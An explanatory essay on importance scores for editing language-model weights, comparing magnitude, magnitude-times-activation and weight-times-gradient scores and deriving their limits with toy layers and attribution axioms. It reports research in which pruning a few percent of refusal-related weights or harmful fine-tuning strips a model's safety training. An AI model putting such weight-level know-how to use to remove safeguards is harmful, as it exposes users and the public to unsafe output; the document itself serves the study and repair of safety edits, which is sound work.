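# Importance scores for safety editing and the attribution properties they should satisfy

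## What are importance scores, and how do safety edits use them?

A large language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's billions of weights, and training sets their values. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around this safety training) often succeed, and a little further training on bad examples can undo it. One response is to edit the model directly by finding the weights behind the bad behaviour and changing only those.

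To choose which weights to change, an editor gives each weight, or each group of weights, an importance score, which is a number that ranks how much it matters for some behaviour. The editor then changes the ones with the highest scores. The scores in common use come from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by setting some of its weights to zero, where the aim was to find weights the network could do without.

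### Layers, data and the behaviour at stake

Most weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, its input activations, and returns

y = Wx + b

where W is the weight matrix and b an optional list of constants. The entry W_ij sets how strongly input j feeds output i, so row i of the matrix holds all the weights that produce output i. Language models stack these layers in blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The block adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and every later block reads from that total. A layer's output is therefore only raw material: what it does to the final text depends on the layers above.

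Activations exist only when text runs through the model, so a score that uses them must be computed on a set of prompts and responses, called calibration data. For general pruning this can be almost any text, but for safety work the choice determines which behavior the score measures. Researchers looking for the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests run harmful prompts paired with refusals. They pair the same kind of prompts with compliant answers when looking for the weights behind harmful output.

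To test whether an edit worked, some researchers count the harmful prompts that get a reply without a stock refusal phrase, and others have a second model flag unsafe replies. A model that produces only gibberish may well pass a check for unsafe content, so researchers also measure utility, the general abilities that a safety edit should leave intact, usually as accuracy on standard tests. An importance score that takes into account more than a single layer also needs one number to represent the behaviour, called a harm measure. Common choices are the log-probability that the model gives to a harmful response and the gap between its logits (raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) for complying and for refusing.

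### Three scores

The oldest score is plain magnitude:

S_ij = |W_ij|

It needs no data at all, and pruners got good results with it on smaller networks. On large language models it fails badly, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, trace the failure to the inputs. A handful of activations in these models run to about 100 times the usual size. A small weight on a huge input can add more to the layer's output than a big weight on a tiny one, and magnitude alone cannot show this. Their score, known as Wanda, multiplies the two:

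S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here X_j is the vector of input j's values at every token (a word or piece of a word) in the calibration data, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, suppose a layer has two outputs and the calibration data is a single token. A weight of 0.5 connects an input of 10 to output 1, and a weight of 2 connects an input of 1 to output 2. The second weight scores higher by magnitude alone (2 against 0.5), but the first scores higher by magnitude times activation (5 against 2).

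Sun and colleagues built this score to find weights that could be deleted without harm. They computed it on 128 stretches of web text, compared the weights within each row, and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without any retraining. With half of its weights deleted, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 54.2% on seven tests, compared with 60.0% for the intact model and 46.9% for one pruned by magnitude alone. The score takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the model, and its success made it popular. It approximates how much a deletion disturbs the layer's own output and doesn't account for effects on later layers.

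The weight-times-gradient score does look further along:

S_ij = |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

The loss L is a number that grows as the model does worse at producing some target. For a language model, it is usually minus the log-probability of the calibration response. The gradient ∂L/∂W_ij is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W_ij changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so if the loss were linear in that weight, the loss would change by −W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij. The score is the absolute value of this predicted change.

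This also began in pruning, with *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), which removes redundant connections before training. It gives every connection a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and differentiates the loss with respect to the switch. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows algebraically that this derivative equals weight times gradient. One forward and one backward pass gives the estimate for all weights at once. Measuring the ablation effect, the actual change when a weight is zeroed, takes a separate run of the model for every weight, which is infeasible for millions or billions of weights.

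Lee and colleagues deliberately dropped the sign because, in an untrained network, a connection with a strong effect in either direction was worth keeping for training to use. Safety editors need the sign because weights that promote harmful answers and weights that suppress them need opposite treatment. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the sign and delete only weights whose removal should make the harmful response less likely.

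### From the bottom of the ranking to the top

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) brought both data-dependent scores into safety research in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, computing them on safety-trained language models. They noted that magnitude times activation concerns the change in a layer's output, while weight times gradient concerns the change in the final loss. Their calibration data were harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals. They then deleted weights that ranked high for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing about 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards from zero to over 90%, with only a mild loss of utility.

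Pruning removes the lowest-scoring components and aims to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, whereas safety editing acts on the highest-scoring components to produce a specific effect. The good record of these scores in pruning shows that low-scoring components are mostly dispensable, but it does not establish whether the highest-scoring ones are those that drive a particular behaviour.

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea that deleting the weights behind harmful answers might restore a model's safety, just as deleting the weights behind refusal breaks it. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples. If some of those examples are harmful, the model loses its safety training, whether or not anyone intended it.

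1. The company trains the base model to be safe, here on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers.
2. The customer's data go in. In the default experiment these are 5,000 examples, four-fifths of them an innocent task (telling positive from negative film reviews) and one-fifth harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. The company takes 2,000 other harmful prompts with harmful answers, runs them through the damaged model, and records the input activations at the layers.
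4. It computes the magnitude-times-activation score of each weight on these data.
5. It marks the highest-scoring fraction of the weights and sets them to zero. No training follows, and the customer receives the model as it now stands.

Scoring and deletion take about two and a half minutes. To test the method, Huang and colleagues gave the model 1,000 new harmful instructions and used a moderation model to flag unsafe replies. They averaged the results over five runs, in which the harmful share of the customer's data ranged from zero to half. The repair reduced the share of flagged replies from 73.5% to 60.9%, so most harmful instructions still got an unsafe reply. Accuracy on the customer's task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When asked what to steal from a defence contractor, the fine-tuned model listed confidential documents before the repair and answered that there was nothing to steal after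 it.

The edit is also coarse. The paper states a default of deleting the top 20% of the weights, although its sweep lists the main result under 10%. In that sweep, deleting only 1% left 73.6% of replies unsafe, while deleting 25% left 57.0% unsafe but lowered accuracy to 80.1%. For comparison, Orgad and colleagues report sharp reductions in harmful answers from deleting around 0.001% of the weights or less, using a signed weight-times-gradient score and a rule that spares weights important to ordinary tasks.

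*Antidote* also reports two tests of whether its score depends on harmful calibration data. When Huang and colleagues recomputed the ranking with harmless data instead, an average of 68.5% of replies were unsafe, against 67.4% with harmful data. They also varied the number of harmful examples. With none, the score reduces to plain magnitude, and 72.1% of replies were unsafe; with 1,000 examples, 69.3% were. They conclude that the harmful data are necessary, but the evidence for this looks weak, since the gain from using harmful rather than harmless data is only about eleven replies on 1,000 test instructions. Either the weights that carry harmful text are largely the weights that carry any text, or the score doesn't distinguish them well.

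### Restoring, retraining and scaling

An editor can also use a ranking to put weights back instead of zeroing them. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) first measured the damage that pruning does. They used the magnitude-times-activation score to delete half the weights of six models that handle both images and text, and the success rate of attacks rose in all six, by between 2.8 and 15.4 percentage points. Their explanation is that the weights behind refusal contribute little to ordinary tasks, so pruning meant to preserve performance on those tasks removes them.

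To repair a pruned model, Li and colleagues first turn each attention head (one of several parallel units in the attention part of a block) down to almost nothing and measure how far the model's internal response to harmful prompts shifts. They select the heads with the largest shifts. Within those heads, they give each deleted weight a safety score, computed on refusals of harmful requests, and a utility score, computed on harmless exchanges. They then restore the weights that rank high for safety and whose utility scores fell just below the cutoff. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL, pruning had raised the success rate of attacks from 1.9% to 14.5%, and the restoration lowered it to 11.0%. Restoring roughly two weights for every million deleted therefore recovered a little over a quarter of the lost safety. In the other models, the method recovered between 15% and all of it.

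*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses restoration, in this case after harmful fine-tuning. It builds a reference model with exaggerated safety training, looks for layers whose safety-critical weights have drifted from the reference, and copies the reference values into them. On a task like the one in *Antidote*, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 61.1% to 22.8%.

An editor may instead retrain the selected parts and freeze everything else. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the units inside the MLP by how well their activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, then trains only the high-scoring units, in groups that share an update. It trained 0.4 million parameters on average and reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on text models from 44.5% to 1.1%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) solves algebraically, without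 training, for the change in the chosen weights that makes a harmful request in a less common language produce the same safety activations as one in English.

Scaling components is gentler than deleting them. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, multiply the output weights of selected attention heads and MLP units by a constant to strengthen refusal. Across six models under one standard attack, the share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy fell by 1.7%. An earlier paper, *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), scales parameters down to make a network forget particular training examples. It selects parameters that matter more to those examples than to the rest, and dampens them because deletion treats a parameter just over the threshold like one far above it.

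These operations depend on the score to different degrees. Retraining can work even with a mediocre selection of weights, because the training step can still find good values for them. Zeroing has no second step to correct a mistake, and scaling up a unit that works against refusal weakens refusal further.

The word "neuron" has several meanings in this literature. Wei and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for a single weight, *NeST* uses it for a unit of the MLP, and elsewhere it means a whole row of a weight matrix. A claim about "3% of neurons" may therefore refer to weights, MLP units or rows.

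### Crediting inputs, crediting weights

Feature attribution, an older practice in machine learning, divides the credit for one prediction among the features of the input. For example, it can estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network labeling an image as a fireboat, or how much each word contributed to it labeling a review as angry. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution using a function F of n variables, an input x, and a baseline x′ that represents absence, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of n numbers, one for each feature's contribution to F(x) relative to the baseline.

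A common way to score input features is "gradient times input", which multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it. If we hold the prompts fixed, treat the weights as the variables, and take zero as the baseline, the same method gives weight times gradient. Other attribution methods carry over to weights just as directly. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, add up the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, and *SInGE* (2022) adapts the idea to pruning by following weights down to zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for crediting input features, training examples or internal components all rest on perturbation, gradients or linear approximation, and share evaluation criteria.

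Feature attribution is relevant to safety edits because of those criteria. Researchers in that field learned early that a convincing picture is weak evidence that an attribution method works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still highlighted the same pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie in the method, the model, or the artificial images created for the test. They could not design an experiment to distinguish these causes, so they proposed axioms that any sensible attribution should satisfy. Neither the axioms nor the idea of a randomisation check depends on the variables being pixels. For example, if a method shouldn't credit a pixel that the function ignores, the same seems true of a weight that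 the function ignores.

The analogy with pixels has limits, because a pixel belongs to one image, whereas a weight acts on every token of every prompt. A weight's score therefore has to pool many cases. However, the effect of removing weights is easier to interpret. Photographs with grey patches may never appear in the network's training or use, so it is debatable what its response to them shows. A safety editor intends to release a model with some weights set to zero, so the effect of zeroing them is the quantity of interest, and anyone with the model can measure it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the first-order score only to nominate candidate weights and gets its causal evidence by zeroing them and observing what the model does.

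Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that pruning, the search for circuits inside models and safety editing all assume that a score separates the parts that matter from those that don't, and that researchers rarely test this assumption directly. The two-output layer from earlier shows how it could fail. Suppose the later layers don't use output 1, and the harm measure is three times output 2. Magnitude times activation still ranks the weight into output 1 higher, with a score of 5 against 2. But zeroing that weight doesn't change the harm measure, while zeroing the other lowers it by 6.

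In this toy case, the score measures reachability, which is whether a sizeable signal passes through the weight into its layer's output, regardless of what later layers do with it. An editor needs to know the weight's causal contribution, which is how much and in which direction the harm measure changes when only that weight changes. In a real model, the two may overlap often enough for an edit to work anyway. The central question is whether the scores used for safety edits track a weight's causal contribution to harmful output or only its reachability.

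## What does magnitude times activation measure?

The magnitude-times-activation score has an exact meaning, but only for the layer's own output. Deriving the score shows which quantity it would need in order to track a weight's causal contribution.

### One weight

At token t of the calibration data, input j has the value X_jt, and the weight W_ij adds W_ij·X_jt to output i. Zeroing the weight takes that amount away and leaves every other output alone. Over all tokens, the amounts taken away form the vector W_ij·X_j, and the length of this vector is

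|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

which is the score. It is also the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the change in the layer's whole output. For a single weight, then, the score is not an approximation at all, provided the layer's inputs stay the same.

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) gives the same identity for a whole column of weights. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which shifts each of them slightly. If the weights leaving input j shift by ΔW_j, the squared change in the output is ‖ΔW_j‖² · ‖X_j‖².

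Sun and colleagues compare their score to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from the 1980s that used second derivatives to estimate how much each deletion would raise the training loss. They explain that their score comes from a similar calculation, but uses the error in one layer's output instead of the training loss.

For that local target, *Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) shows that the score gives the best choice when a pruner removes one weight and leaves the others unchanged. *STADE* (2025) reaches the same criterion only for a layer that has no constant term b and whose inputs average zero, because it also lets the pruner change b. The pruner can then remove an input that always has the same large value without changing the layer's output, since b can take over its contribution, so only the input's variation around its mean matters. Safety editors who zero weights without adjusting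 b also lose the mean's contribution, so the full norm is correct for them.

### Several weights

Safety edits zero many weights at once. Weights in different rows feed different outputs, so their squared effects on the layer simply add up. Two weights in the same row feed the same output, and their contributions can reinforce each other or cancel:

‖W_ij·X_j + W_ik·X_k‖² = (|W_ij|·‖X_j‖)² + (|W_ik|·‖X_k‖)² + 2·W_ij·W_ik·(X_j · X_k)

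If we zero two weights that feed the same output, the squared change in that output, summed over the calibration data, is the sum of their squared scores plus a cross term that the scores leave out. Suppose the calibration data is one token, both inputs equal 1, and the weights are 3 and −3. Each weight scores 3, and zeroing either one moves the output by 3, but zeroing both doesn't move it at all. If both weights are 3, zeroing the pair moves the output by 6, so the squared change is 36, while the squared scores add up to only 18.

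SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method, uses a matrix of the dot products between every pair of inputs. Sun and colleagues show that keeping only the diagonal of this matrix removes the cross term, which turns SparseGPT's criterion into the square of theirs and greatly reduces computation. There are too many possible sets of weights to find the best one, so Ilin and Richtarik use the same score to pick weights, then jointly adjust the surviving weights in each row to compensate for the loss. When they removed two of every four weights from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, the basic form of their method averaged 52.7% on seven tests, compared with 47.4% for the score alone and 65.6% for the intact model.

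*Antidote* zeroes a tenth or more of the weights without such an adjustment, so the scores of the zeroed weights give only an upper bound on how much each output changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, derive a similar bound for an edit that makes models less willing to lie, or to write sexist content, when told to. They score each weight by multiplying its magnitude by a contrast, which is high when the weight's input is much more active under the bad instruction than under a matching good one, and rescale the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. By the triangle inequality, the average change in an output is at most the strength of the edit times the sum, over the edited weights that feed that output, of magnitude times average activation.

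Their contrast is meant to keep this ceiling low for good instructions. In the default setting for lying, if every edited weight has a positive contrast, the ceiling under the good instruction is at most 0.37 times the ceiling under the bad one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that a lower ceiling does not imply a smaller actual change, and that the derivation holds the layer's inputs fixed, whereas an edit to an earlier layer alters them. They conclude that the bound guarantees nothing about how the edited model behaves, and they test its behavior separately.

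### The missing factor

To get from the layer's output to harm, let H be the harm measure and let δ_it be the rate at which H changes as output i changes at token t. This one number sums up, to first order, everything that the later layers do with that output. The chain rule then gives the gradient for a weight as

∂H/∂W_ij = Σ_t δ_it · X_jt

so zeroing the weight changes H by approximately

ΔH ≈ −W_ij · Σ_t δ_it · X_jt

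By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is never larger in size than the product of the lists' lengths. Therefore

|W_ij · Σ_t δ_it · X_jt| ≤ |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂ · ‖δ_i‖₂

where δ_i is the list of output i's sensitivities at every token. The first two factors on the right are the magnitude-times-activation score, and the third is missing from it. This is the precise sense in which the score measures reachability: |W_ij|·‖X_j‖₂ is the size of the signal that the weight delivers to its layer's output, and δ_i describes what becomes of that signal afterwards.

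The inequality gives only an upper bound on a weight's first-order effect. A low score means that this effect is small, unless the output the weight feeds is extremely sensitive, but the effect can be zero even when the score is high. The score's success in pruning, which removes low-scoring weights, therefore doesn't carry over to the highest-scoring weights.

Apart from the weight's own magnitude, the formula depends only on the input j, not on the output i. Two weights of equal magnitude that leave the same input therefore get the same score, whichever outputs they feed. The contrast of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues has the same limitation, since it replaces one number per input with another. It can identify inputs that are more active when the model is instructed to lie, but not which outputs lead to the lie.

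Work on pruning and model analysis has also noted the gap. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) points out that scores based on magnitude may rank functionally inactive parameters highly because they leave out the sensitivity of the loss. It adds that plain gradients can favour parameters too small to matter, and so it combines magnitude and gradients. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to the magnitude-times-activation score, citing earlier work which found that first-order gradients still helped. Its gradients are regional, covering part of the network instead of the whole path to the final loss, so they restore only part of δ.

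### Where the ranking goes wrong

For a single token, the sum over t has one term, so the first-order effect has size |W_ij|·|x_j|·|δ_i|. All weights in a row share the same δ_i, so unless δ_i is zero, magnitude times activation and weight times gradient rank them in the same order. The two rankings can differ only when an editor compares different rows or pools several tokens.

A method can avoid comparing weights across rows. Sun and colleagues rank weights within each row and remove the same share from every row, and Wei and colleagues do the same when they look for safety-critical weights. However, this edits every row to the same extent, including rows whose outputs have no bearing on harm. Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows worked consistently better for language models, even with plain magnitude as the score. The shared δ_i may be part of the reason, but not all of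 it, because they saw no such advantage in image classifiers, where the same algebra holds. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rank weights across a whole matrix, so their selection does depend on comparisons between rows.

Pooling tokens can reverse the order of two weights even within a row. Suppose two weights of 1 feed the same output. Over two tokens, the first weight's input is 3 and then 0, and the second's is 0 and then 2, so their scores are 3 and 2. If H depends on the output only at the second token, with δ = (0, 1), zeroing the second weight lowers H by 2, but zeroing the first does nothing because its input is 0 at that token.

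Researchers already deal with this by hand when they choose which tokens to count. Wei and colleagues use only the activations on the response, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use only those on the prompt. Each choice crudely approximates δ by giving some tokens zero weight and the rest equal weight. Neither choice is obviously right, because attention can carry what a layer computes on the prompt into the response.

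Xu proposes weighting tokens by how sensitive the loss is to them. In place of the plain squared activation of input j, he uses

α_j = (1/n) · Σ_t ‖δ_t‖² · X_jt²

where n is the number of tokens, the loss takes the place of H, and ‖δ_t‖ is the length of the gradient across all the layer's outputs at token t. If that length is the same at every token, α_j is just the mean squared activation times a constant, and activation alone ranks the inputs correctly. In simulations where the length varied strongly, ranking by activation found only 38.9% of the most sensitive inputs, and the weighted version found over 99%. These were controlled numerical experiments and not tests on a language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism without telling us how large the problem is in practice.

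Even this version assumes that the gradient has no preferred direction among the outputs. It therefore treats them as interchangeable, which corrects the comparison between tokens but not between rows. A finer version, which Xu traces to another quantization method, keeps each output's sensitivity separate and sums δ_it²·X_jt² over the tokens. Multiplying the square root of that sum by |W_ij| would give a score with no missing factor, but it would still be unsigned.

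Xu warns that the average gradient of the training loss is close to zero near the end of training, because positive and negative contributions from different tokens cancel out. The loss on individual tokens may still be very sensitive to a weight, so a weight-times-gradient score that sums over tokens before taking the absolute value can be tiny for a weight that affects a lot of text. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average, which prevents cancellation between examples but not between tokens within an example.

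Training doesn't minimise a harm measure like the logit gap between complying and refusing, so the gradient of that gap has no particular reason to vanish. Contributions from different prompts may still cancel, though. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the editor wants to know. If zeroing a weight makes half the prompts more harmful and the other half less, the total over the calibration data doesn't change, but an editor would probably still want to know about that weight.

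### A layer with three outputs

A small example shows how much damage the missing factor can do. The layer has two inputs, with values 4 and 1 on a single token, and three outputs:

- h1 has weights 1 and 2, so h1 = 1·4 + 2·1 = 6
- h2 has weights 1.5 and 0.5, so h2 = 1.5·4 + 0.5·1 = 6.5
- h3 has weights 1.25 and 1, so h3 = 1.25·4 + 1·1 = 6

The later layers turn these outputs into the harm measure H = h1 + 0·h2 − h3. The first output promotes harm, the second makes no difference and the third suppresses harm. At the start, H = 6 − 6 = 0.

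| Weight | Magnitude times activation | δ of the output it feeds | Change in H when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to h1 | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| Input 2 to h1 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| Input 1 to h2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 to h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 to h3 | 5 | −1 | +5 |
| Input 2 to h3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose an editor zeroes the two top-scoring weights, which have scores of 6 and 5. The first has no effect on H and the second lowers it by 5, so zeroing both raises harm from 0 to 5. The editor should have zeroed the weights ranked third and fourth, which would have lowered H to −6.

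The edit still fails if weights are ranked within rows, because zeroing the top weight of each row changes H by −4 + 0 + 5 = +1. Weight times gradient, in its usual unsigned form, correctly gives the weights into h2 a score of zero, but it ranks the suppressing weight first with 5 and a promoting weight second with 4. Zeroing those two also raises H by 1. Only a signed score picks out the two promoting weights.

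H is linear in this example, so the first-order estimates are exact. In a real model, zeroing a weight is a large step through a nonlinear function, so weight times gradient can also be wrong. The example is also deliberately unfavorable to magnitude times activation, because the strongest signals go to the wrong outputs.

### The case for leaving gradients out

Some researchers know what gradients offer and still choose to do without them. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, look for the MLP units behind refusals in models that handle both images and text, across ten languages. Once they have found these units, they train only the weights that feed them. They score a unit by its average activation times the length of its output-weight vector, the column of weights through which the unit writes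 its value into the layer's output:

score of unit k = ‖ā_k · w_k‖₂

Here ā_k is the unit's average activation on the calibration data and w_k is that column of weights. This score is similar to magnitude times activation, but it applies to a whole unit instead of one weight. It also averages the activations before measuring the length, so a unit that is at +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half scores zero, while a score based on the norm would rank it as very active.

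Shi and colleagues argue that the two factors complement each other, because activation measures how strongly a unit responds to harmful input but not whether that response has any effect downstream, while the length of the output weights measures how much the unit could influence downstream computation but not whether harmful input activates it. They also give practical reasons for using a forward-only score instead of gradients: it doesn't depend on a particular loss or target response, it avoids backward signals that can be noisy and unstable, and it allows consistent comparisons across languages and datasets.

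The practical reasons have some merit. A gradient is only as good as the harm measure H it is computed from, and a good measure is hard to choose. If H is the log-probability of one stock refusal in English, the gradient may mostly reflect the weights that produce that wording, and the editor would need a comparable target in each of the other nine languages. The cancellation Xu describes also supports the concern that backward signals are unstable.

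The argument about downstream influence is weaker. The length of w_k measures how strongly the unit writes to the layer's output, but later layers may not use that output. On one token, the first-order effect on H of silencing the unit is −a_k·(w_k · δ), where a_k is the unit's activation and δ is now the list of H's sensitivities to all the layer's outputs. The size of this effect depends on the angle between w_k and δ as well as on their lengths. Even a unit with very large output weights has no first-order effect on H if H is insensitive to changes in the direction of w_k. Reversing w_k reverses the sign of the effect but leaves the unit's score unchanged.

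A score that uses no target response still depends on a choice of behaviour. When Shi and colleagues collect activations, they add a prompt telling the model that the input is harmful and that it must refuse. This prompt specifies the behaviour, as a target response would for a gradient. Their score then finds units that are strongly active and strongly connected while the model is being told to refuse. It still measures reachability, but under well-chosen conditions.

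They do have causal evidence that the selected units matter. Masking them raised the success rate of harmful requests made mainly in text from 19.6% to 58.4%, while masking random units raised it only to 20.7%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues similarly found that, on the largest model they tested, their edit raised the share of honest answers when the model was told to deceive by 42 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random weights of the same magnitudes raised it by 10 points.

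A forward-only score can therefore beat chance by a wide margin. But neither result comes from magnitude times activation alone, because both methods also use harmless data to filter out components that are highly active on all inputs. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues dropped that contrast and scored by activation under only one kind of instruction, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, at least doubled. This would be expected if the weights that score highest without the contrast carry a great deal of signal for every purpose.

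### High impact need not mean fault

Work on repairing image classifiers had already run into this problem in 2019. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, present Arachne, a method that corrects a classifier's mistakes by changing a few of its weights. It works as follows:

1. Arachne takes images that the classifier gets wrong, along with some that it gets right.
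2. It looks only at the weights entering the final layer and ranks them by the gradient of the loss on the wrong images. It keeps the top of this ranking.
3. For each weight it has kept, it computes the "forward impact", which is the weight times the activation entering it.
4. It selects the weights on the Pareto front of the two measures, meaning those that no other weight matches or beats on both while being strictly better on at least one.
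5. It searches for new values for the selected weights, rewarding values that correct the wrong images and keep the right ones right.

Forward impact, ignoring its sign, is magnitude times activation on a single input. Sohn and colleagues do not rely on it alone, because the weight with the highest impact is not necessarily the cause of the mistake. They treat impact and gradient as separate, competing objectives. They take this precaution even though Arachne edits only the final layer, where a weight acts directly on the classifier's output. In the middle of a language model, a weight's signal may pass through dozens more layers before it reaches the answer.

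Arachne reduced the most frequent type of mistake in one trained classifier by 27.5%, without extra training data. Later repair methods have kept its two measures, forward impact and gradient loss. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) builds on them to find the weights behind unfair decisions, such as when a classifier makes more errors for one race or gender than for another.

Whether Arachne's selection rule picks a useful weight also depends on what the editor does next. In the layer with three outputs, the gradients of H have sizes 4 and 1 for the weights into h1, 0 for both weights into h2, and 4 and 1 for the weights into h3. Keeping the four largest removes both weights into h2, including the one with the highest magnitude-times-activation score. Among the remaining four, the weight from input 1 to h3 ties for the largest gradient and has the highest impact, so it alone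 is on the Pareto front. This weight suppresses harm. It is a good choice for Arachne because the search can make a weight larger as well as smaller, and doubling this one lowers H by 5. An editor who can only zero the weight would raise H by 5 instead.

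## Should scores be zero for irrelevant weights, carry a sign and add up?

In the layer with three outputs, scoring weights by magnitude times activation ranks a null weight first and a weight that suppresses harm second. The axioms of feature attribution are relevant to both faults.

### The axioms, restated for weights

Sundararajan and colleagues state their axioms for a function F, an input x and a baseline x′. For weights, the harm measure H takes the place of F, and the model's full list of weights W takes the place of x. The baseline W′ is then another setting of the same weights, such as all zeros. The axioms become:

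- **Sensitivity:** if W and W′ differ in a single weight and H differs between them, that weight gets a non-zero score.
- **Dummy:** if H doesn't depend on a weight, whatever values the other weights take, that weight scores zero.
- **Completeness:** the scores sum to H(W) − H(W′).
- **Linearity:** if H is a·H₁ + b·H₂, each weight's score is a times its score for H₁ plus b times its score for H₂.
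- **Symmetry:** if swapping two weights never changes H, and the two have equal values in W and equal values in W′, they get equal scores.

A further axiom, implementation invariance, concerns different networks that compute the same function.

Most of these properties come from economics, where they govern how people who share a service should split its cost. The best-known solution there is the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the harm measure when the weights in the set S have their trained values and all the others have their baseline values. With n weights, the Shapley value of weight i is

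s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in H when weight i switches from its baseline to its trained value, taken over every order in which the weights could switch. Integrated gradients move all the weights together instead:

IG_i = (W_i − W′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂W_i (W′ + α(W − W′)) dα

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all five axioms, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to the smaller of two variables, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give the first variable a score of 1 and the second 0, while the Shapley value gives each of them ½. If the variables were weights and the function were the harm measure H, zeroing either weight would lower H by 1, but neither method gives both weights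 a score of 1.

The axioms therefore rule out some scores but leave more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the only methods satisfying dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance are those that add up gradients along paths from the baseline to the input that never double back. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is false, because a method using a path that doubles back can satisfy all four too. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if H can only rise on the way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved several corrected uniqueness results in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

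The Shapley value also requires a choice about how to define a feature's absence. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that Shapley methods give very different results because they make this choice differently. One version averages the model's output over the data that match the features still present. In their example, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature x that is correlated with y, but this version still gives x half the credit. Weights have no such data distribution, so for weights the choice is which baseline to use.

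### The baseline decides the question

A score with a baseline of zero measures what a weight's whole value contributes, while a score with an earlier checkpoint as the baseline (a copy of the model saved before some stage of training) measures what the weight's change since then contributed. The same weight can have a positive score under one baseline and a negative score under the other.

The weight from input 1 to h3 is now 1.25. Suppose it was 2 before a harmful fine-tuning run, and no other weight changed. Then h3 was 2·4 + 1·1 = 9 and H was 6 − 9 = −3, so the fine-tuning raised H by 3. The gradient of H with respect to this weight is −4. The weight's signed score against zero is 1.25·(−4) = −5, so the weight suppresses harm. Its score against the checkpoint from before fine-tuning is (1.25 − 2)·(−4) = +3, so its change during fine-tuning caused the whole increase in harm. Both scores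 are correct, because zeroing the weight would raise H by 5 and restoring its old value would lower H by 3.

The baseline should therefore be the value that the edit will give the weight. For an edit like *Antidote*, which deletes weights, the baseline is zero. For one like *NLSR*, which copies weights from a safer model, it is the weight's value in that model. For an edit that restores pruned weights, it is the original value, because the weights are currently zero and a baseline of zero would give them all a score of zero.

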